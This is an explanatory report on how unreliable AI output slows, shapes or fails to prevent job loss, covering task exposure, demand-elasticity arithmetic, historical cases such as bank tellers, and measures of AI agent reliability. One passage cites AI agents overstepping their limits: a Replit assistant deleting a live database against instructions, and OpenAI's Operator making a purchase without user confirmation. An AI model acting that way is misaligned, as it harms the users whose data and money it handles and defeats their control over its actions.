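# Reliable but Imperfect Automation: How Errors Slow, Shape or Fail to Prevent Job Loss

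## Background: jobs, tasks and the argument about errors

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Often a machine takes over part of a job, and the worker continues to do the rest and perhaps supervises the machine as well. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, has mostly entered work this way. Its output is usually right but sometimes badly wrong, and correct and incorrect output can look the same. A company that uses such a tool therefore has to decide who checks the output, and that decision affects how many people it continues to employ.

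Economists who study how automation affects jobs start by breaking jobs into tasks. A task is a unit of work that an employer can assign to a person or a machine, such as reading one scan or writing one function (a small piece of a computer program). A job is the set of tasks that one worker does for a wage. In partial automation, a machine does some of a job's tasks and a person does the rest.

The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, takes a project manager as the example. The job consists of coming up with ideas, writing them up and getting colleagues' feedback, making presentations, and a good deal of rote work such as approving time sheets. AI can already do much of the rote work and help with the presentations. Here is how the week might look, with made-up hours to make the arithmetic visible:

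| Task | Hours a week without AI | Hours a week with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coming up with ideas | 8 | 8 |
| Writing ideas up, getting feedback | 16 | 16 |
| Making presentations | 6 | 3 |
| Time sheets and logistics | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 29 |

The five hours that remain in the third and fourth rows go on reading what the tool produced and putting its mistakes right.

A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could help with or do. The best-known figures come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They counted a task as directly exposed if access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) would at least halve the time a person needs for it. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have half or more affected.

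By that test, two of the project manager's four tasks are exposed, so the job is 50% exposed. Those two tasks took up 40% of the hours, and the tool saves 27.5% of the hours. None of these percentages shows how many project managers will lose their jobs, because that depends on what the employer does with the time saved.

People still read exposure as a forecast of job loss. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent a weekend on a dashboard that ranked occupations by exposure, and it went viral as evidence of coming job losses even though his site warned against reading it that way. Imas notes that Eloundou and colleagues had also been clear that they measured whether AI can play a part in a job, not whether the job can be eliminated.

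### What people mean by losing work to AI

Suppose a firm employs forty of these project managers and has no more projects to run than before. (Cheaper work can attract more of it, which would change the figures here.) The tool frees 440 hours a week, or eleven full-time jobs. The firm could dismiss eleven people, or wait for eleven to leave and not replace them. It could put all forty on a 29-hour week, or keep them all on full time and give them other work. It might also find that the job has become easier to fill, and pay less for it. People call all of these "losing work to AI", but they affect workers very differently.

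Unfilled vacancies are the easiest form of job loss to overlook, because nobody is dismissed. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes the Beige Book, the US Federal Reserve's collection of anecdotal reports about the economy. Many of the Fed's contacts said that even modest use of AI would let them "not refill some jobs" or "skip a recruiting class of entry-level workers".

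A count of layoffs can entirely miss jobs lost to AI, as a simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) shows. In the simulation, AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, and layoffs accounted for somewhat more of the lost jobs than reduced hiring did. When AI cost the same as a person, firms dismissed nobody, yet unemployment rose by 9.2 points because they hired fewer people. Unemployment rose less with the cheaper AI because it led firms to expand. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and probably should not be relied on.

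Automation can also change a job's pay and duties, sometimes in unexpected ways. The labour economist David Autor compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and tracked changes in wages and employment, in work he discussed in a talk covered in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025). Once knowing the routes and busy corners was no longer special knowledge, more people could work as taxi drivers. The number of drivers rose by 249% between 2000 and 2020, while their wages stagnated. Proofreaders lost simple tasks, such as laying the proof and the copy side by side, and gained harder ones, such as checking a text against the rules of grammar and composition. Their pay rose, but their numbers fell.

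The kind of task a machine removes matters at least as much as the number of tasks it removes. More people can do what remains of a job when a machine takes over the expert part, and fewer can when it takes over the drudgery. Autor's data end in 2018, before ChatGPT, and he does not claim to know which kind of task AI will mostly remove.

Changing workers' duties can also postpone job loss. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, observes that companies can move staff to other tasks when AI makes their old role less relevant, which reduces the immediate harm. A freelancer who sells one service has fewer other tasks to switch to.

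Here, "displacement" means a fall in the amount of human labour that employers want for given work, whether through layoffs, unfilled vacancies or shorter hours. Lower pay and changed duties can occur with or without displacement. The taxi drivers, for example, did badly on pay for two decades without any displacement.

### The argument from errors

Capability is what an AI system can do at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it succeeds, and how bad its failures are. The argument that errors keep people employed rests on the gap between the two, and it goes like this:

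1. Current AI systems make errors at a rate that matters.
2. Errors that nobody catches are costly.
3. Catching them takes people.
4. Employers therefore keep people.
5. So displacement is slower than the capability of AI suggests.

None of these is silly, and each of them can fail.

The error rate at which mistakes start to matter depends on the work, and it can be very low. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that a person may still need to check all the work of a model that is right 99% of the time, because nobody knows in advance where the bad 1% is. Employers have long lived with human mistakes too, but Tawil responds that AI still adds to the cost of checking if its errors are harder to spot, or do more damage, than human ones. Better models don't automatically fix this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026),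 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues list three cases that support the second premise: an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot advised businesses to do illegal things. In law, a court can throw out a brief because it cites a single case that doesn't exist. But many errors in office work do little harm, and no sensible employer pays someone to look for clumsy sentences in internal emails. The premise holds only for some tasks, so the argument applies at most to jobs that include those tasks.

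The third premise is partly about money. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of a worker who can hand a task to AI, includes the costs of running the AI, checking the result, and redoing the task when the check turns up an error. A quick look finds the obvious mistakes. Finding the others may take an independent recalculation or a call to an expert, and at some point the worker might as well have done the task alone. Checking may also stay expensive where people still do it, because developers can most easily train AI on problems whose answers a computer can mark, such as a coding exercise with a built-in test. Tawil infers that models will go on failing longest at work where the failures are hard to find. That seems right, but the premise would stop being true if software could do the checking, because catching errors would then take far fewer people, or none.

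The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument. Automation that needs someone to check it can still eliminate jobs. Tawil gives a stylised example of a supermarket where four self-checkout kiosks replace four cashiers, and one employee oversees the kiosks because they sometimes go wrong, so three of the four jobs are lost.

The forty project managers fare better, but some of their jobs are still at risk. If the tool never erred, nobody would have to spend those five hours a week reading and correcting its output, and it would free 640 hours across the firm, or sixteen jobs' worth. Because it does err, it frees eleven jobs' worth, so the errors protect five of the sixteen jobs.

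Employers have other options besides careful checking. They can decide not to use the tool because checking is too expensive, in which case everyone stays. They can also let the mistakes through if they don't much mind them, and then the errors protect no one's job. "Keep people" is also vague, because a firm can keep its experienced staff to check the machine and stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anyone.

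The conclusion is only a claim about speed. Displacement could be slow and still be large in the end, and it could be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with errors. Companies keep their data in dozens of old systems that don't fit together, and licensing rules in medicine and law restrict what AI may do. Tawil notes that factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity, even though electricity worked well. In the Kenyan study, online freelancers are often cheaper than the AI that would replace them. So if few jobs disappear in the next few years, that alone won't confirm the argument. Confirming it would also take evidence that employers held back because of errors and the cost of catching them.

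### Who expects fast displacement and who expects slow

Tawil sorts people in the public debate into three groups, by when they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how strong they expect the forces that create new jobs to be. "The alarmed" expect reliable AI within five to ten years and weak job creation. They include Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and the economist Anton Korinek. "The patient", who include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu, expect reliable AI to take more than ten years and job creation to be moderate. "The excited", among them the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, disagree with one another about when AI will be reliable but think job creation will be strong, or at least that it could be. Autor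 is on the cautious side of this last group and thinks good results are possible if societies use AI well.

Tawil lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the alarmed, but according to Fathom's *Old Playbooks, New Disruption*, Altman has since said that the entry-level job losses he had expected hadn't happened and that he no longer foresaw a "jobs apocalypse".

The argument from errors is made mainly by the patient, who expect slow change because AI makes mistakes, because there are limits to what it can do at all, and because organisations are slow to adapt. The excited also use the argument, since a machine that needs supervision creates work for supervisors. The alarmed accept that employers will want people to verify what AI produces, especially in law, medicine and finance, but expect this to take fewer people, and for a shorter time.

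### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out many steps from one instruction, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the November update from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, the best recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents inside the company that carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction, while people still choose the priorities and judge the results. Agents still make errors, however. METR's headline lengths have usually referred to tasks that a model gets right about half the time, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) used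 that standard in reporting a figure of about twelve hours for the leading model in March. In OpenAI's own data, as reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs a trained model. Results are weaker still when no automatic test can establish whether the work is good. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its staff to use, the staff found none of them useful.

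## How automating part of a job changes the number of jobs

The firm with forty project managers had eleven jobs' worth of labour to spare because its number of projects had not grown. Few firms are in exactly that position. When project management gets cheaper, clients may ask for more of it, and the firm then needs some of the spare labour again. How much it needs depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

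### The basic formula

Start with a service whose only cost is labour. A machine takes over a share s of the labour in each unit, and for the moment the machine is free. Each unit now takes (1 − s) times as much labour as before. If competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls to (1 − s) times its old level. Suppose demand has the same elasticity, written ε, at every price. Customers then buy (1 − s)^(−ε) times as much as before. Employment is the labour in each unit multiplied by the number of units, so:

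new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−ε) = (1 − s)^(1 − ε)

Here is what happens when the machine takes over 40% of the labour:

| Demand elasticity | Labour per unit | Quantity sold | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.60 | × 1.00 | −40% |
| 0.5 | × 0.60 | × 1.29 | −23% |
| 1 | × 0.60 | × 1.67 | none |
| 1.5 | × 0.60 | × 2.15 | +29% |

Every row has the same machine but different customers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, the economist James Bessen (2019) uses calculus to get the same result. He shows that when output per worker rises by 1%, employment changes by (ε − 1)%, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Employment therefore falls if the elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one.

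That is awkward for the argument that errors protect jobs. The project managers' tool would take over 40% of their hours if it never erred, and takes over 27.5% once they have spent five hours a week checking it. Put both figures into the formula, starting from forty jobs:

| Demand elasticity | Jobs if the tool never errs | Jobs if people must check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 34 |
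| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 47 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the need for checking leaves five fewer jobs than there would be without it, because it keeps the price of the service higher and customers buy less. People who expect errors to save jobs in an occupation are assuming, usually without saying so, that demand for its work is inelastic (an elasticity below one).

### Automating most of a job and automating all of it

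If the machine does all the work, s equals 1 and employment is zero whatever the elasticity, because producing a unit takes no labour. Just short of that point, however, the formula can give very large job growth. With an elasticity of 1.5, automating 99% of the work multiplies employment by ten, and automating the last 1% reduces it to zero.

This cliff is partly an artefact of the free machine. A machine that costs something puts a floor under the price, so sales stop growing while the labour in each unit keeps shrinking. The table keeps the elasticity at 1.5 and adds a machine that costs a tenth as much as the labour it replaces:

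| Share of labour automated | Employment, free machine | Employment, machine at a tenth of labour's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +29% | +17% |
| 80% | +124% | +35% |
| 95% | +347% | −9% |
| 99% | +900% | −72% |
| 100% | −100% | −100% |

Employment can therefore rise for a long time as automation advances, then fall well before the last task is automated. A worker at the stage shown in the second row of that table would have good reason to think that automation creates jobs, but this would no longer be true at the next stage.

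Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds a similar reversal in the value of human work. He models a task with two steps, neither of which can fully replace the other. If machines can do only the first step, adding machines makes people scarcer relative to the work left for them, so wages and labour's share of income rise. If machines can do both steps, people compete with them in both, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. The basic model takes the number of workers as given, so it is better evidence about pay than about the number of jobs in an occupation.

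His example is photography. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, after decades of partial automation, while a team of fifteen founded Instagram. The comparison makes the theory look somewhat stronger than it is, because Kodak's count includes the people who made film, while Instagram's leaves out the workers at other companies who build the phones its users take pictures with. Still, it illustrates how an industry can keep hiring through decades of automation and then shrink when someone finds a way to deliver the whole service without the remaining human steps.

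Benjamin Todd applies this reasoning to the whole economy in *How not to lose your job to AI*, a guide published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He argues that average wages will rise before they fall, because the tasks AI can't do become bottlenecks and therefore more valuable. He cites GATE, a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI. On its default assumptions, wages rise about tenfold, then crash in the late 2030s when machines take over the last human tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising indefinitely.

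Standard theory gives some support to the first half of Todd's claim. In *Automation*, a review of the research, Restrepo (2023) shows that automation raises the average wage in a competitive economy where firms can get all the machines they want at a steady price. But a particular group's wages can fall even as the average rises, if automation saves firms little money and the displaced workers can't easily move to other tasks. Todd grants that automation can badly disrupt the jobs it reaches. A translator whose work disappears would gain little from a tenfold rise in electricians' pay unless she could become an electrician.

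### What the formula leaves out

Most services have costs besides labour. If wages make up half the price, automating 40% of the labour cuts the price by only 20%. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 16%, whereas it would rise by 29% if labour were the only cost. Keeping employment unchanged would take an elasticity of about 2.3. The results are the same if labour is a firm's only cost but the firm keeps half the saving as profit. A firm that keeps all the saving sells no more than before and needs 40% less labour.

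The price of the machine also matters. If it costs 70% as much as the labour it replaces, the same automation cuts employment by 27% even with an elasticity of 1.5. Cheaper machines that do the same tasks therefore lead to smaller job losses, contrary to a common fear. *Partial Job Automation* (Mouton, 2025) models jobs as made up of several tasks and also finds that job losses ease as the price of equipment falls. This benefit is limited if the machines also become able to do the remaining tasks.

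The least safe assumption is probably that the elasticity stays the same. In the nineteenth century, US output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the work took more than three times as much labour. Later productivity gains had the opposite effect. American makers of woven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand together, with trade doing some of the damage, especially since the mid-1990s. His estimates of elasticity near the start and end of each industry's history are:

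| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

He calls these estimates very rough, but the fall from well above one to nearly zero is too large for that to matter much. His explanation is that people have many uses for a product and value some more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy a set of clothes and go without curtains. When the price falls, they buy curtains too, and people who couldn't afford the clothes can now buy them. Once most people have as much cloth as they want, a further price cut raises sales very little.

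For AI, this makes the size of the unmet need more important than the speed of the technology. If many people want legal advice and can't afford it, cheaper advice could mean more work for lawyers for a while. But companies that already file all the tax returns they owe won't file more if the price halves. Bessen limits his argument to the ten or twenty years after 2019, because demand may eventually be met and because AI may eventually replace whole occupations, in which case more demand would no longer help the people in them.

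The result also depends on whether the formula uses the elasticity for a single firm or for the whole industry. The first firm to automate can take customers from its rivals, so it may face an elasticity of 4, and with 40% of the labour automated it would more than quadruple its workforce. If the industry's elasticity is 0.5, the industry still loses 23% of its employment once every firm has automated. Restrepo reports that studies usually find that firms that adopt automation grow relative to competitors, but he warns that this reveals little about workers as a whole. He also considers the emphasis on demand elasticities misplaced for questions about total employment or wages, because elasticities mainly affect how business moves between firms and industries. Restrepo's objection does not undermine Bessen's narrower claim, which concerns employment in the industry that automates. Bessen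 accepts that jobs lost there may reappear elsewhere.

The formula also assumes that wages stay fixed and that automating part of a job leaves the rest of the work unchanged. It measures hours instead of people, and it treats the tasks in a job as separable, which they often aren't.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task model drops that last restriction. Making a product requires many tasks, and firms give each one to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Automation happens when a machine becomes able to do a task that previously only people could do. Workers lose that task. This is the displacement effect. Production also gets cheaper, so firms produce more and want more people for the tasks that machines don't do. This is the productivity effect. In the basic formula, (1 − s) is the displacement effect and (1 − s)^(−ε) is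 the productivity effect.

The formula leaves out the model's remaining effect, the creation of new tasks for people. If automation has cut employment by 23%, new tasks must add 29% to the remaining work to restore employment to its earlier level. New tasks may also pay well. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that new work pays higher wages because few people yet have the expertise it requires.

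A machine can displace a lot of labour without raising productivity much. Suppose labour makes up 60% of a firm's costs and a machine takes over a tenth of the labour, or 6% of total costs. If the machine does those tasks 5% more cheaply, the firm saves 0.3% of its costs. If it does them at half the price, the firm saves 3%. Workers lose the same tasks in both cases, but the smaller saving creates hardly any extra demand to make up for it, so the worst tool for workers may be one that is only just worth adopting. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save this little "so-so" technologies. An AI tool could easily be one if it is expensive to run or its mistakes are expensive to fix.

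Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, tested the model on 500 groups of US workers from 1980 to 2016, sorted by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the US. In a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation, wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. A 10% gain in new tasks was associated with an 8.5% relative rise in wages and 26% more hours. Because these figures compare groups, they don't capture any productivity gain that benefited every group equally. They are strong evidence that displacement hurts the workers affected, but they don't tell us much about whether automation reduced employment overall.

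The combined effects of displacement and productivity are easier to see with industrial robots, which raised output, but not by enough to prevent job losses. According to Restrepo's review, a US industry that went from no robots to ten per thousand workers increased its value added (sales minus bought-in inputs) by 12.5% and cut employment by 6.25%.

Growiec criticizes the task model for building in a good outcome for workers through two assumptions, that machines will never be able to do some tasks and that they won't be able to do new tasks at first. If AI can do a new task as soon as it is invented, the task creates no work for people. Earlier technologies couldn't do this, so we can't tell from the historical evidence on new tasks whether AI will.

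### Which tasks the machine takes

Two occupations can lose the same share of their tasks and end up in opposite places. In 1980, American accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of rule-bound work that computers later took over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate what happened to them by 2018:

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
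|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them to resolve discrepancies and handle awkward cases. Inventory clerks lost the pricing and record-keeping, the skilled part of their job, and kept the counting and stocking.

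Autor and Thompson explain the divergence with a model in which each worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't, and can do only tasks at or below their own level of expertise. Automating a job's simple tasks therefore narrows entry and raises pay, as it did for proofreaders. Automating the expert tasks widens entry and holds pay down, as happened with taxi drivers. In the model, the loss of tasks acts like a fall in demand for workers, while a change in the expertise required acts like a change in their supply.

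To test this across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a way to measure expertise, and they used vocabulary. A task description full of uncommon words that nearly always belong to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology, probably describes expert work. They then scored the tasks that each occupation had lost or gained between 1977 and 2018. *Beyond Job Displacement*, their plainer account of the work, reports that when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely occupations differ), its wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction from required expertise.

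The paper acknowledges in a footnote that weak demand could also explain the fall in accounting clerks' employment. Its model assumes a demand elasticity above one for each occupation's output, but if companies didn't want many more accounts as accounts got cheaper, employment would have fallen anyway. With an elasticity of 0.45, halving the labour per set of accounts reduces employment by 32%, which matches the actual fall. Weak demand doesn't explain why pay rose by 39%, though pay could have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left. Booming demand for warehouse work probably also boosted the number of inventory clerks. The pattern across hundreds of occupations is more persuasive than this famous pair.

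The expertise result suggests that when people stay on to check AI, who can do the job depends on how much skill the checking takes. If spotting a subtle error takes more skill than producing the first draft did, the job becomes harder to enter, and beginners are the most likely to be shut out. If the tool does the difficult part and people only confirm that it has filled in the right form, more people can do the job and it will probably pay less.

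### Bank tellers, twice

Bank tellers are the usual example of automation that did not reduce the number of jobs. *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (Econlife, 2015) reports that the number of cash machines in the US grew from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Tellers became a smaller share of the US workforce between 1980 and 2010, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016), even though their number grew.

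Bessen argues that ATMs made bank branches cheaper to run, and Finch Capital's *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs* repeats this explanation. An average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

With thirteen-twentieths as many tellers per branch and 1.43 times as many branches, these figures imply 7% fewer tellers in urban branches. The overall rise must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from branches outside the cities or from different years. The number of branches grew partly because they became cheaper, but also because Congress loosened the limits on opening them across state lines in 1994. New branches offset most of the displacement, but the example doesn't show that cash machines created jobs.

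The example of bank tellers also doesn't support the argument from errors. Banks kept tellers because customers still came to branches for things the cash machines couldn't do, and because there were more branches, not because the machines' counting had to be checked.

The number of US tellers rose between 2002 and 2007 but has since fallen. *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, estimated that there were 526,750 tellers, and the May 2007 edition estimated 607,960. The estimate fell to 544,150 in May 2011 and 423,570 in May 2020. The bureau's *Tellers* page, which uses figures from its projections programme, gives 339,200 for 2025, about 44% fewer than in 2007. The bureau expects the number to fall another 13% by 2035.

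The writer David Oks blames the iPhone for the decline in teller jobs in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026). The timing of the early decline doesn't prove this, because the iPhone came out in 2007, just before a financial crisis that hit banks hard. But the longer decline fits his explanation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the fall in branch visits to online tools, such as paying in a cheque by phone. The Richmond Fed's *Branch Banking* reports that closures spiked as customers realised they didn't need to bank locally, especially at large banks with good online services. It gives the profitability of deposits as the main reason for closures, and that depends on customers' readiness to move their money for better interest rates as well as on technology.

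Cash machines took over some of the work in a visit to the branch, which the basic formula handles well. But the formula can't represent the effect of phone banking, which removed the reason for the visit. Demand fell for the whole bundle of tasks, including those no machine could do. Bessen draws a related distinction in his count of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Automation largely explains the disappearance of only one, elevator operators, whereas telegraph operators disappeared because people stopped sending telegrams. Tellers now look more like telegraph operators, and a 1995 study of which teller tasks a machine could do would have missed the fall in demand.

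### Layoffs and missing vacancies

Banks can cut teller jobs without dismissing many people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a net loss of about 4,500 teller jobs a year up to 2035, but it also expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who retire or move to other work. In principle, banks could manage the entire decline by leaving some of those openings unfilled. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* found that job postings for tellers had fallen by almost two-thirds, far more than employment had.

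Fofanah's simulation from October 2026 separates these two routes to job loss. In it, 300 people look for work at 25 firms, each of which starts with eight positions. Each AI system applies to five firms in every round, while people have to search for openings. A firm dismisses a worker if an adequate AI is available and would save enough in wages over twelve rounds to cover the cost of dismissal.

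When AI costs 70% of the human wage, about twelve fewer people have jobs at the end. When Fofanah made dismissal too expensive for any firm, employment still fell by five. He attributes those five lost jobs to reduced hiring and the other seven to layoffs. Most dismissed workers found new jobs, but because AI was also applying for every opening, other people missed out. Dismissals stop once AI costs 90% of the wage, because the saving no longer covers the cost of dismissing anyone.

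In Fofanah's simulation, AI raises unemployment less when demand is more elastic. The increases are 7.2, 4.1, 0.7 and 0.3 percentage points at elasticities of 1.5, 2, 4 and 8, and 23.7 points if firms can't add or remove positions at all. The basic formula also links higher elasticity to better employment, but it gives job growth at an elasticity of 1.5, where the simulation gives the largest losses of the four. The results differ because Fofanah models full automation, one position at a time. His AI systems fill whole positions instead of taking 40% of a job and leaving a person the other 60%, so AI can also fill the openings that extra demand creates.

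A simulation like this can show that a chain of events is possible and which assumptions it depends on. Fofanah's suggests, for instance, that a ban on layoffs could leave a good part of the job loss in place. He ran each version thirty times and gives margins of error, but these only measure random variation between runs, not the chance that real firms behave differently. He also fixed wages, so people can't keep a job by accepting lower pay, and the AI workers in his model never make mistakes that someone has to find and pay for.

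## What reliability means, how it is measured and how fast it improves

Real AI systems make mistakes, unlike the ones in Fofanah's simulation. An employer deciding how many people to keep needs to know how often a system fails, whether its failures are predictable, and how serious they are. An average success rate measures only the first. A tool that gets 90% of orders right might fail on the same kind of order every time or on different ones each day, and its mistakes might be as minor as shipping socks in the wrong colour or as serious as refunding a customer ten thousand dollars.

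### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and industrial process control judge whether a machine is dependable. They found four recurring concerns (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and turned them into twelve measures for AI agents.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. It was measured by running each task five times. A task gets full marks if all five runs end the same way and no credit if the results are mixed, so an agent that fails every time can get a perfect score. This is deliberate, because the score is meant to measure reliability separately from capability.

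Robustness is how well an agent keeps working when conditions change. One measure divides the success rate on reworded instructions by the success rate on the original ones, with the score capped at 1. For example, if an agent handles 80% of requests worded like "I want to cancel my subscription" but only 60% when they are reworded like "please end my plan", it scores 0.75.

Predictability is whether anyone can tell when the agent has probably failed. After each task, the agent reports how confident it is. The researchers then compare every success with every failure, and the score is the share of these pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 1 means that its confidence separates successes from failures perfectly, while 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and is right 90% of the time is well calibrated, but its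 confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors.

Safety here means how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of the violations (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high). An agent with low-severity violations in 8% of tasks and an agent with high-severity violations in 2% of tasks both score 0.98, though few companies would consider them equally acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. For agents that act on outside systems, it adds two more dimensions, recoverability and governability.

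### One success in eight tries, or eight out of eight

Developers often report how likely a model is to succeed at least once in several tries. A company that uses the model for routine work usually cares about how likely it is to succeed every time. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for k tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that all succeed = p^k

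| Success rate per try | At least one success in eight | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | nearly 100% | 17% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 92% |
| 99.9% | nearly 100% | 99% |

The middle column applies to a mathematician who needs only one correct proof out of eight and has software that can reject the wrong ones. A shop whose chatbot must answer all eight customers correctly should be judged by the last column.

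Estimates of the figures in the last column can be very noisy. *AgentWorld* (2026), a proposed test for AI agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight trials out of ten, and puts its chance of eight successes in a row at 2.2%. That figure is the share of all possible sets of eight of those ten trials that contain no failure. One more success would have raised it to 20%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 17% chance of eight successes in a row, so ten trials are far too few to estimate that chance reliably.

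Real attempts also aren't independent, because some tasks are harder than others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, gave GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of 48 tasks. The model got 54% of them right at least once and 31% right all three times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 54% rate of succeeding at least once would imply only about a 1% rate of succeeding all three times. The model must have been able to do some of the tasks dependably and others hardly at all.

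### Failing on known cases and failing at random

Whether failures cluster like this makes a great difference to how much work is left for people. Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices to enter, and a person needs six minutes to enter one or two minutes to check one. It can choose between two tools that are both 90% accurate. One fails on every handwritten invoice, and a tenth of the invoices are handwritten. The other fails on a random tenth. Here are the hours of human work with each, with a third tool added that errs at random but reports low confidence on 200 invoices, including 90 of the 100 it gets wrong:

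| Tool | What people do | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Enter all 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Fails on handwritten invoices | Enter the 100 handwritten ones | 10 | 0 |
| Fails at random | Check all 1,000 and redo 100 | 43 | 0 |
| Fails at random, with useful confidence | Check 200 and redo 90 | 16 | 10 |

(The table assumes that people never make a mistake themselves, which is generous.)

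The company can divide the work cleanly between machine and person only with the handwriting tool. Both tools are wrong equally often, but the one with random errors leaves people more than four times as much work. A better confidence score would remove most of that extra work without making the tool more accurate. People who expect errors to protect jobs should therefore watch predictability at least as closely as accuracy.

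Real systems fall somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives an agent the same sorts of task every week can find out by trial which ones the agent completes every time. This is much harder if every task is new.

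### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier work had found free of errors. They repeated the tasks, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

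Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of model releases, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones on GAIA. *New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, puts the scores for consistent outcomes between 30% and 75%. Most models handled crashed servers well but did substantially worse when someone reworded the instructions. On one of the benchmarks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to do a task. Safety looked better because the newest models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained common.

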